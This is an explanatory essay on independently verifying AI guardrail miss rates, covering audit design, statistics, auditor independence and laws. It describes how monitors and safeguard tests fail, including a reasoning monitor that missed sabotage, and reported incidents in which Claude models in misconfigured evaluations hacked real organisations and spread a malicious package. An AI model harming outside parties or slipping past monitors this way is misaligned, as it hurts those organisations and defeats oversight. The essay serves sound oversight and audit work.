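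Disclosures make a developer's own miss rate stronger evidence if they make it harder to report a low figure for a bad guardrail. The most valuable disclosure is probably a public commitment, made before the test, to use a particular policy, set of cases, threshold and product version, and to publish the result whatever it is. That would prevent a developer from reporting only the best of ten tests. A developer that has already run the test can still say how many versions and test sets it tried and give all the results.

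Readers also need the number of violations, where they came from, whether the developer used them in training or design, and the false-positive rate at the same threshold. With the result for each case, readers could recalculate the miss rate without the violations they consider doubtful. Publishing the cases themselves would let others check the labels, but developers could then train future guardrails on them. A developer can publish a random sample of the cases and keep the rest secret.

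Disclosure has limited effect if nobody uses it. In the study of highly cited trials, 90% of those with a public protocol favoured the sponsor, compared with 84% of those without one, a difference that could be due to chance. A published plan lets readers catch a developer that changed its test halfway through, but only if they compare the plan with what the developer did.

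## What would independent verification of a miss rate involve?

Suppose a developer reports that its guardrail misses 5% of violations, and a customer asks an outside body to verify the figure. The outside body could check the developer's arithmetic, repeat the developer's test, or make its own estimate of the miss rate.

Checking the arithmetic takes the least work. The developer provides a list with each test case's label and the guardrail's decision, and the verifier recounts. This would catch a counting error or a wrong denominator, and it might explain the puzzling 6.6% that Anthropic published for the first stage of auto mode. But the verifier would still be relying on the developer's cases and labels.

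The verifier repeats the test by running the same cases through the same version of the guardrail. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, recommends that auditors repeat a sample of a company's own tests, partly because this can expose cherry-picked results. But if the developer tuned its guardrail on those cases, repeating the test will give the same misleadingly low miss rate.

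A fresh estimate uses violations the verifier has found or written. OpenAI arranges some of its outside testing of models' abilities this way, with each team using its own methods to reach its own assessment. The customer needs a fresh estimate to learn much about violations the developer hasn't tested.

A fresh estimate can't show whether the developer reported its own test honestly. If the repeat gives the published 5% and the fresh estimate gives 25%, the developer probably reported its result correctly, but its test was easier than the verifier's. If the repeat gives 15%, either the published figure was wrong or the guardrail has changed. A customer who wants to know how good the guardrail is and how far to trust the developer needs both the repeat and the fresh estimate.

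### Eight steps and the access they need

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British think tank RUSI that Google supported, describes three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds fuller documentation and a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible words. White-box access includes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its training data.

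Black-box access is enough to send a guardrail 100 invented violations and count how many get through. A full verification needs more.

| Step | Access the verifier needs | What black-box testing alone can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the policy and the claim | The full policy and the instructions for labellers | What the guardrail is supposed to block |
| 2. Record the version and settings | Configuration records for the test and the live product | Whether customers get the version tested |
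| 3. Draw the sample | Logs of all actions, including those that passed or skipped the guardrail | Which violations occur in real use, and how many reach the guardrail |
| 4. Label the cases blind | The context of each action, such as the user's requests | Whether a real user authorised the action |
| 5. Add unseen test cases | A way to run cases without the developer keeping them, and records of the training data | Whether the guardrail trained on similar cases |
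| 6. Fix the analysis in advance | The threshold in use | Whether customers' guardrails use the same threshold |
| 7. Publish the result | The right to publish, and a list of the developer's other tests | Whether the developer has worse results it hasn't published |
| 8. Re-test after changes | Notice of every relevant change | Whether a change affects only some users |

White-box access to the model wouldn't meet all these needs, because the weights contain no record of what users' agents did. Hurel and colleagues list seven types of access, from queries to computing hardware, but don't include records of users' traffic. For verifying a miss rate, those records and the settings are usually more useful than the weights.

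### Writing a claim that can fail

A testable claim about a miss rate specifies the period, settings, unit, denominator and limit. An example is "In November, with default settings, the guardrail let through at most 10% of the agent actions that version 3 of the policy forbids, including actions that bypassed the guardrail." The claim "Our guardrail misses 5% of violations" is too vague to verify.

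The policy may need rewriting first. AISI suggests starting from the company's usage rules and turning each "users may not do this" into "the safeguards must prevent users from doing this". Two people can then separately label 20 trial actions. Where they disagree, the verifier can clarify the rule before anyone knows which answer would help the developer.

Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should define their own measures and criteria for success rather than just confirm the company's choices. They also acknowledge that there are no generally accepted criteria for auditing advanced AI systems yet, so each verifier has to justify its own.

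### Testing the version that customers use

An operator can change a guardrail's miss rate without modifying the main model, for example by relaxing a threshold, swapping the classifier or sending some users to a different model. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift". OpenAI says evaluators testing safeguards under attack should describe the safeguard settings, the software around the model, the attack method and the effort allowed.

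Outside testers often work on a version that customers never use. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave them early checkpoints, versions saved during development. Results from a checkpoint apply to the released product only if nothing relevant changed before release. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors use statistical signatures to check whether the company deployed the model they tested. For a guardrail, the verifier would also have to compare the instructions, thresholds and fixed rules in the tested and deployed versions.

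A dishonest developer could recognise the verifier's account and apply stricter settings to it, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars reduced their emissions when they detected a test. A verifier can make this harder by running some cases through ordinary accounts under other names.

### The test environments that were open to the internet

Testers can also be wrong about their own set-up. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes exercises in which Claude models had to break into the computers of fictional companies. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor its evaluation partner, Irregular, knew.

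In six runs, the models broke into the systems of three real organisations. In one exercise, a fictional company shared its name with a real website, and the model attacked the real company. In another exercise, the model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic found the incidents only in July 2026, when it reviewed 141,006 runs after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models. The two organisations it had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

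According to a commentary in the security publication SC Media, OpenAI had a similar case in a test with Irregular, and Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to the same fault in one scenario. One mistake by a tester can therefore affect several developers' results.

These exercises measured the hacking ability of models running without their usual guardrails, so no miss rate was affected. A similar mistake could easily distort a guardrail test, though. Suppose a guardrail misses 5% of violations, but 10 of the 100 violations in a test run on a server where someone has switched the guardrail off. All 10 get through, along with about 4.5 of the other 90, so the measured miss rate is 14.5%. If the tester recorded the settings of each run, they can remove those 10 cases and recalculate. Otherwise, they may have to discard the whole test.

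The SC Media commentary recommends keeping a dated record of every run, including:

- the version of the test environment;
- the network access that was actually in force;
- the permitted targets;
- the model and its safeguard settings;
- whether other customers shared the environment;
- where the evidence is stored.

Everyone involved in the Anthropic tests believed that the environment was closed. The software should therefore record what the machine could actually reach during each run instead of copying the intended settings from a contract.

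The commentary also recommends two contract terms. One would require the tester to warn every customer whose runs used a faulty set-up, even if the fault came to light in someone else's test. The other would let customers ask which of their past runs the fault affected. Readers of a published miss rate would need the same warning.

### Drawing the sample from a complete log

The verifier should draw its own sample from a log of everything the agents attempted, because a developer that chose the sample could pick a quiet week or leave out a troublesome customer. The log has to include actions the guardrail allowed and actions that never reached it. The verifier can sample these with the stratified methods for live traffic.

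The verifier can ask for a cryptographic hash of the log before drawing the sample, so that the developer can't secretly remove records after learning which ones the verifier wants. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a record. It doesn't show that the log was complete to begin with.

Even a developer that is trying to find everything can overlook records. In a follow-up to its July account, Anthropic said its first search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of these for review by Claude, which found the four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

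Finding four out of four known incidents is weak evidence that a search finds nearly all incidents. Even if the four were a random sample of all such incidents, the result would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 53%, at which the search would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The search's designers also knew what the four looked like beforehand, so the search may be better at finding those four than at finding others.

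A verifier can test whether a log is complete by running its own sessions through ordinary accounts and later looking for them in the log. If it runs 59 sessions and all of them appear, it can be 95% confident that the log is missing less than 5% of sessions of that kind. Sessions of other kinds, such as those on a customer's private servers, would need a separate check.

### Labelling without seeing the guardrail's decision

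The labellers should receive passed and blocked actions in random order, without the guardrail's decisions. They should also judge each action before reading the agent's explanation of it, because the explanation could mislead them. Anthropic tested several monitors on the July incidents. One, which checked a model's written reasoning for sabotage and recklessness, would have missed the malicious software package because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as a simulation.

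Labellers need the user's messages and facts such as who owned a deleted file, so labelling exposes more private data than any other step.

The verifier should state in advance how it will settle disagreements. For example, two people could label each action separately, and a third could decide the cases where they disagree. If some actions remain doubtful, the verifier can calculate the miss rate twice, once counting them as violations and once counting them as non-violations.

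The developer may know something the labellers don't, such as a user's rule that already allowed the command. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving the developer a set opportunity to correct factual errors and add context, recording its objections, and using arbitration if the two sides can't agree. But a developer can look up its own guardrail's decisions, so it will be tempted to dispute only the labels that produced misses. The verifier can compensate by rechecking a random sample of the catches just as strictly.

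### Keeping the test cases secret

Live traffic may contain few violations of the most serious kinds, so the verifier will probably also need invented cases that the developer hasn't seen. But a guardrail usually runs on the developer's servers, so the developer receives every case the verifier sends.

Brundage and colleagues say companies should promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's test material without consent. They also suggest adding canary data, distinctive items that can later reveal whether a model trained on the test set. Canaries may work less well for a guardrail that answers only "allow" or "block", because it can't recite what it has learned.

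The verifier can also mix old cases with new ones of similar difficulty and compare the miss rates. If the guardrail misses 3% of the old cases and 15% of the new ones, the developer has probably trained on the old cases or fixed those particular failures. The verifier should then base its estimate on the new cases. Because it has to keep writing new cases, a secret test set is a continuing expense.

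### 29, 46 or 61 violations

To verify a claim such as "at most 10% missed", the verifier needs to decide in advance how many violations to test and how many misses to allow. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of at most c misses in n independent violations is

Σ C(n, k) × mᵏ × (1 − m)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to c

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n violations. For 95% confidence, this chance must be 5% or less when m is 10%. If the verifier allows no misses, the formula reduces to 0.9ⁿ. This is 5.2% for 28 violations and 4.7% for 29, so the test needs 29. It needs 46 if the verifier allows one miss and 61 if it allows two.

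| Violations tested | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 10% | If it is 5% | If it is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 4.7% | 23% | 56% |
| 46 | 1 | 4.8% | 32% | 77% |
| 61 | 2 | 4.9% | 41% | 88% |
| 180 | 11 | 4.6% | 81% | almost 100% |

All four tests are about equally likely to fail a guardrail that misses 10% of violations, but the small ones also often fail a guardrail that meets the claim. One that misses only 5% would fail the smallest test 77% of the time, so failing a small test doesn't prove that the miss rate is above 10%. A developer confident that its guardrail misses only 5% should ask for a test with about 180 violations.

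The verifier also can't start with the smallest test and extend it after each failure. Suppose it tests 29 violations, extends the test to 46 if the guardrail misses one, and then to 61 if it misses two. A guardrail that misses 10% of violations would pass at one of these stages about 9% of the time, nearly twice the intended risk. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering the questions, measures and criteria for success before any results are known, which would rule this out.

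Correcting labels can also leave the test with too few violations. If a guardrail misses 3 of 61 violations and the developer shows that the user had authorised one of the missed actions, 2 misses in 60 remain, which is one violation fewer than the test needs. The verifier should therefore prepare spare cases and fix the order in which it will use them.

These numbers hold only if the violations are independent and all had the same chance of selection, so a stratified sample needs a weighted calculation. The 10% limit also applies only to the mix of violations tested, so a guardrail could pass while missing every violation of a rare but serious kind.

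### Publishing the result and letting it expire

The contract should let the verifier publish the miss rate whatever it is. Brundage and colleagues describe audits that let a company fix problems before publication. If the company does fix the guardrail, the report should give the miss rates from before and after, because the earlier rate is better evidence of how the guardrail handles violations its developer hasn't seen.

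They say an audit report should state its scope, anything it left out and why, its level of assurance, and the reasons for its conclusions. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditors should count that against it, as financial auditors do. The verifier may have to withhold the details of each miss until the developer has fixed the weakness, but that is rarely a reason to withhold the rate, since an attacker would learn little from it about how to get through.

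A verified rate should also lapse when the product changes. Brundage and colleagues propose certificates that specify the model version, the safety settings and the form of deployment. The auditor would flag or downgrade a certificate after a material change, but the field hasn't agreed on what counts as material. For a guardrail, material changes should include at least a new classifier model, new instructions, a different threshold and new rules about which actions skip review.

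Between full tests, the verifier can send the guardrail the same small batch of cases every day. A sudden shift in the guardrail's decisions would suggest that something had changed, even if the developer hadn't announced it. This check needs only black-box access, but it can't detect changes that don't affect the verifier's own accounts.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits of a whole company. At each higher level, auditors get more access and have to take less on trust.

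| Level | Length and access | What auditors could still miss | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; queries, some internal information, safety classifiers on or off | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Already |
| 2. Moderate | Months; partial view of the model, samples of test logs, incident records, staff interviews | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026 |
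| 3. High | Several years; full access to models and records, continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several audit teams | Entirely new ways to cheat | Possibly late 2027 |

The first level is enough for a useful new estimate of the miss rate. A verifier that can switch off the classifiers can tell the guardrail's blocks from the model's own refusals, which testers often can't do from outside. The second level includes repeating the developer's test and confirming the deployed version. The dates given for the third and fourth levels depended on large investments starting soon.

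The paper estimates that an audit would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000 at the first level, $1 million or more at the second, and several million a year at higher levels. Verifying one guardrail's miss rate is much narrower and should cost less, though reviewing tens of thousands of passed actions could still be expensive. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that carry out such evaluations, so they may benefit if companies adopt the proposal.

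Some developers have begun to grant deeper access. Anthropic's agreement with METR covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. It runs for an initial eight weeks and can be extended. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI will give four evaluators access to internal resources such as model checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect a model covertly working against its developers. Apollo's access includes flagged behaviours and records of interventions. To estimate how much the safeguards miss, Apollo would also need a sample of what they didn't flag.

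### What could go wrong when outsiders get access

Developers have real reasons to limit access. Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts and identified seven risks:

- theft of the model;
- theft of the knowledge needed to rebuild it;
- tampering with the model;
- ways past its safeguards;
- accidental exposure of information;
- stolen login details;
- access that continues after the work ends.

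In 2023, for example, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the model's weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

The report rates each risk as low, medium or high for each type of access, with the caveat that the ratings are only indicative and some of the threats are still theoretical. The most dangerous type of access is the ability to change the model's internals, but a verifier doesn't need that to measure a miss rate. Test results are more of a concern here, because a list of everything a guardrail missed would be very useful to an attacker. The report rates the risk of accidental exposure as high for evaluation data and results.

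The remedies it proposes are mostly ordinary security practice. Technical measures include hardware security keys, logins that expire automatically, and environments that block data export. Procedural measures include vetting staff and logging their sessions. Contracts can require evaluators to report breaches promptly, destroy data afterwards, and tell the developer about weaknesses before anyone else. The duty to tell the developer first shouldn't let the developer block publication of the miss rate.

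### Private data, secure rooms and cryptographic proofs

Users' sessions contain source code, passwords and personal messages, and most users haven't agreed to let an outside auditor read them. A verifier could restrict the sample to users who consent, but their agents may do different work from everyone else's. Automatic redaction helps, but it can remove details the labeller needs. Replacing a password with the note "working password for a live database" would protect the secret and still show why uploading it was dangerous.

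Secure review rooms are the most practical arrangement at present. The verifier's staff would read the records on the developer's premises or on locked-down computers, and take away only totals and approved notes. Companies already use such "clean rooms" to examine each other's confidential information before a merger. This protects users from leaks, but people outside the developer would still read their sessions.

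A secure enclave protects data with hardware instead. It is an isolated part of a processor that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read, and outsiders can check which program it is running. A verifier could test the developer's guardrail inside the enclave without revealing the test cases to the developer or seeing the guardrail's weights. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and AISI have tried this with software from OpenMined, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

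Cryptographic proofs are further from use. A developer could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a published miss rate follows from a particular set of records without revealing the records. In principle, it could also prove that a particular guardrail made each decision, but doing this for a large language model takes far more computing than running the model. Either proof would cover only the calculation, so the miss rate could still be misleading if the labels were wrong or the log was incomplete.

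### NIST's face-recognition tests as a model

NIST, the US standards institute, has for years tested face-recognition software on images that the developers never see, including visa photographs and police mugshots. Companies and universities submit compiled software that fits a standard interface, and NIST runs it on its own computers. NIST then publishes the results for each submission under the developer's name.

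NIST tests software that decides whether two photographs show the same person. It sets each program's threshold to give the same low rate of false matches, then compares miss rates, which measure how often each program rejects a genuine match. A government body could test guardrails the same way, using a secret set of violations and harmless actions and comparing miss rates at a fixed false-positive rate of, say, 0.5%. Every developer would face the same cases, and none could publish only its best private result.

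The biggest difference between testing face recognition and testing a guardrail is in the labels. Whether two photographs show the same person is a matter of fact that government records can usually settle. Whether an agent had permission to delete a folder can depend on how someone reads an ambiguous request, so a guardrail test needs a written policy and a way to settle disputes.

Face-recognition software is also easier than a guardrail to test separately from the product around it. A guardrail may depend on the user's messages, fixed rules and a large language model on the developer's servers. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that moving from a model to a system, and then to several agents, adds sources of variation to the results. A test of the classifier alone would leave out violations that never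 reach it. The version submitted for testing may also differ from the one customers use. That can happen with face recognition too, but companies can change an online guardrail at any time.

Finding test cases would be harder as well. Governments collect millions of photographs in their ordinary work, while dangerous agent actions are rare, are mostly recorded in companies' private logs, and change as agents improve. Attackers also adapt, so even with a secret collection of last year's attacks, people would still need to attack the current version of the system.

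## What makes a verifier independent, and what do laws require?

Customers who distrust a developer's own miss rate may have little more reason to trust one measured by an outside verifier that the developer chose and paid. Suppose five honest laboratories, each with its own test cases, would measure miss rates of 6%, 9%, 11%, 14% and 18% for the same guardrail. A developer that knows their methods can hire the first and truthfully report an independently verified miss rate of 6%. The other four then have a reason to make their test cases easier if they want the work next year.

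In the earlier Bayes' rule example, a verifier's low figure was strong evidence because a bad guardrail had only a 10% chance of getting one. If the verifier's fear of losing the client raises that chance to 60%, its figure is no stronger evidence than the developer's own.

Nobody has measured this effect for AI evaluators, but a field experiment on factory pollution in India measured it for auditors and tested a remedy.

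### Gujarat's auditors missed about two-thirds of violations

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to study 473 of these factories. At a sample of factories under the ordinary rules, they had independent engineering colleges repeat the auditors' measurements without warning.

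The auditors reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the limit for dust and soot from their boilers, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 44.3% of the repeat readings were over the limit, and the auditors falsely reported about 28.8% of all readings as within it. If they rarely reported a compliant reading as a violation, their miss rate was about 65% (28.8 ÷ 44.3).

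Gujarat already had many of the usual safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories that disclosed a price paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably never took the readings.

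### False reports fell by 80% when factories couldn't choose

For a randomly chosen half of the factories, Duflo and colleagues changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- They had the engineering colleges repeat 20% of the auditor's readings, unannounced.
- In the second year, they paid for accuracy, from 35,000 rupees per audit for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

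False reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. If the share of readings over the limit was the same as under the ordinary rules, the auditors' miss rate fell from 65% to about 12%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the factory hadn't chosen the auditor, so the change didn't come from hiring more honest auditors.

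The factories also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. Almost all of the drop came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This is probably because factories responded to honest measurements when they expected the regulator to act on them. The regulator threatened to close or disconnect more than 70% of the factories it found at over ten times the limit, but fewer than 10% of those above the limit by a factor of less than 1.5.

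The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor could take higher pay and still falsify the report, and random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring. Paying for accuracy does seem to have helped, because reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when those payments began. That evidence is weaker because the payments began at the same time for every factory in the reformed group.

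### Repeat checks would have to be more frequent for AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply in other industries, and the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to AI evaluation. Many Gujarat auditors seem to have invented their readings, but there is no comparable evidence that AI evaluators invent results. An AI evaluator that wants to please a client is more likely to accept a narrow scope or write easier test cases. So there may be less false reporting to remove, and it may be harder to detect.

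Repeat checks deter an auditor who does many audits. If each reading has a 20% chance of being rechecked, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has an 89% chance of having at least one of them rechecked. An evaluator that verifies only three guardrails a year would have a 49% chance of facing any check. For AI, a second team would therefore have to recheck most or all verifications. Each check could be more precise, though, because a second team can relabel exactly the same actions from an agent's saved log, while a factory's emissions can change in the ten days or so between two visits.

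Random assignment is harder when there are few evaluators to choose from. NPR cites an estimate of a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide, and many have ties to the same few developers, so a random draw would often pick one with a tie. A new evaluator also needs time to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year for such work.

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. A regulator could charge each developer a fee, put the money in a common fund and pay evaluators from it at a fixed rate.

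### AI evaluators depend on developers for time and access

Developers currently choose their outside evaluators and set the terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before its release, but got four and reduced the scope of its work. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

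Four days would be too short for most serious estimates of a miss rate. The live-traffic audit in the earlier example needed about 480 hours of checking, so 15 people would have to work full time to finish it in four days.

An evaluator that refuses a developer's money can still depend on the developer in other ways. METR takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, but it disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. It also shares a research centre with some AI companies' staff, and some of its own staff have close personal relationships with employees of those companies. Paying evaluators from a central fund wouldn't solve this, because the developer could still withhold access. An evaluator with a legal right to the model and the logs would have less to lose by publishing a high miss rate.

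Anthropic announced in September 2026 that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. That could include the records of passed actions that outside testers rarely see. But Accenture also has a business arrangement to promote Anthropic's products to companies, and according to NPR, neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict of interest. An evaluator can have excellent access but weak independence, or the reverse. Ji and colleagues tested auto mode without Anthropic's involvement, so they had no pressure to please a client, but they couldn't sample real traffic.

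Some ties between verifiers and AI companies are hard to avoid. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with enough expertise have probably crossed paths with the companies during their careers. When verifiers disclose such ties, readers can discount the result, but they won't know by how much.

### Guardrail sellers helped write a guardrail test

Evaluators can also acquire ties while they are still deciding what a test will measure. In March 2026, the security-testing company NSS Labs published a white paper on how businesses should test AI guardrails. Knowles (2026) reported in *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* that the paper had support from F5, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft, all of which sell guardrails. The white paper recommends tests that are independent, adversarial and based on real use, and it covers hostile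 inputs, data leaks through a system's outputs, and agents' actions.

The vendors had useful knowledge to contribute, and nothing in Knowles's report suggests that they distorted the framework. The paper also argues that many companies' AI systems fail basic guardrail tests, which isn't flattering to the industry, although it does make testing look more necessary. The difficulty is that even an honest choice of test cases can determine which product wins. Take two invented guardrails:

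| | Guardrail A misses | Guardrail B misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile inputs | 5% | 15% |
| Harmful agent actions | 40% | 20% |
| Test with 80% inputs, 20% actions | 12% | 16% |
| Test with 50% of each | 22.5% | 17.5% |

A vendor that sells guardrail A would sincerely believe that hostile inputs deserve most of the weight, since it built its product to handle them. A framework can limit this effect by publishing a miss rate for each kind of violation, so that buyers can apply their own weights.

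### 154 of 179 serious findings had no documented fix

A verified miss rate is of limited use if the developer ignores it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The researchers identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), they found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate.

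The 86% is probably higher than the share of findings that companies ignored. A response counted only if it was a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a model change, and the company explicitly attributed it to the finding. A company that quietly fixed the problem would therefore count as not having responded. However, outsiders can't confirm a quiet fix, and an evaluator that never hears about one can't test whether it worked. The findings also cover many kinds of risk besides guardrail misses.

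Governments rarely made companies act either. Of 211 adverse findings the researchers could trace, 40 had a documented influence on policy, and only one case involved binding action. In Gujarat, the dirtiest factories cut their pollution when accurate reports exposed them to serious penalties. AI developers seldom face comparable penalties, so honest verification may change their behaviour less.

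### No law requires a verified miss rate

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who chooses the outside evaluator | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | In force | The platform | Requires a "possible rate of error" but doesn't specify misses |
| EU AI Act | In force | The European Commission, when it uses its power to evaluate | Not required |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; audits start in 2028 | The developer | Not required |
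| California AB 1405 | Signed; registry due by 2029 | Whoever buys the audit | Not required |
| White House accord | Signed; voluntary | The developer | Not required |

The Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring an independently verified miss rate. Platforms must report the accuracy and "possible rate of error" of their automated moderation, and the largest must pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result. But a platform could report the share of automated removals it reversed on appeal, which measures wrongful blocks rather than misses. An auditor could confirm that figure without anyone estimating how many violations got through. The Act also doesn't require a miss rate for a coding agent's guardrail, because it covers online platforms.

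The EU AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, for instance when the developer's documents don't settle whether it complies. The developer wouldn't choose these experts. The power is meant for particular cases rather than regular inspections. The Act otherwise recommends that large developers use outside evaluators, as NPR notes, but doesn't require it.

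Illinois passed the first US state law to require outside audits of advanced AI developers. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that California's and New York's laws on such developers don't require outside audits. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes the change as a move from disclosure to verification and compares it to the Digital Services Act.

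The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to hire an auditor every year from January 2028. The auditor determines whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's section on safety frameworks, which requires each developer to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Since the developer writes the plan, the audit would cover a miss rate only if the developer had committed to one. A developer that promised to miss at most 5% of requests for help with biological weapons could fail its audit by missing more, so the law may discourage precise commitments in favor of vague ones, such as "appropriate safeguards", that are harder to breach.

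It also defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A coding agent that deletes one company's database would normally cause far less harm than that, so most of the misses measured for auto mode are outside the audit's scope.

The law's independence rules resemble the ones that failed in Gujarat. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, pays it and can hire a different one the next year. The law doesn't provide for random assignment or repeat checks. It already makes large developers share the state's cost of running the scheme, so legislators could collect audit fees the same way.

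Some provisions would help a verifier. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for its work, though it can restrict copying and note-taking. The developer must also publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days, and it can't make materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. A misleading miss rate for a weapons filter might break that rule, unless the developer published it in good faith and had reasonable grounds. The fines are small for companies of this size, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

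California's AB 1405, signed in September 2026, regulates auditors. It requires the state to set up a public registry by January 2029, after which nobody may sell or conduct the audits the law covers without registering. The legislative summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) doesn't mention any requirement for developers to have an audit. Registered auditors can't negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, and can't take on an audit if a financial, business or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. That restriction on relationships is broader than the Illinois rule, which may not cover a sales partnership like Accenture's.

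An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from working for the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version doesn't, so an auditor can apply for a job at the company the day after finishing a favourable report on it. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people moving in either direction between auditors and the companies they audit, along with standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors.

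A companion law, SB 813, directs the same state agency to set requirements for organisations that assess the risks of AI systems, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*. Those requirements could eventually specify how to measure a miss rate. A federal discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also has a part on independent verification, but it has no legal force.

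The White House accord of September 2026 has the broadest wording. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to have an outside auditor or evaluator assess whether their "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reprints the text. A guardrail's miss rate would be an obvious thing to measure, but an evaluator could approve the guardrail without estimating it. A guardrail can operate as its developer intended and still miss 17% of dangerous actions.

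Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord doesn't name an auditor or a testing method and leaves the companies to develop standards together. The companies would therefore choose both the test and who runs it. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

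### What mandatory verification would cost

The cost of an audit is probably the smallest problem for the largest developers. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit costs up to $600,000, which is about 0.1% of revenue for a company that just meets Illinois's revenue threshold but 12% for a start-up with $5 million in revenue. A revenue threshold protects small companies from that cost, but it also exempts any widely used guardrail they sell.

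Duflo and colleagues estimated that the reform in Gujarat cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive. A similar calculation for a guardrail would need the harm from each miss and the number of misses that verification prevents, and nobody has good figures for either.

Delay could be a bigger problem. A wait of twenty business days before each release is four weeks, so a developer that updates its guardrail every month would spend most of the year waiting. If agents attempt 100 violations a day and an update would cut the miss rate from 20% to 10%, holding it back for 28 days also lets through 280 more violations. A law could let developers release such updates immediately and require the test afterwards, while keeping the wait for changes that loosen the guardrail or give the agent new powers.

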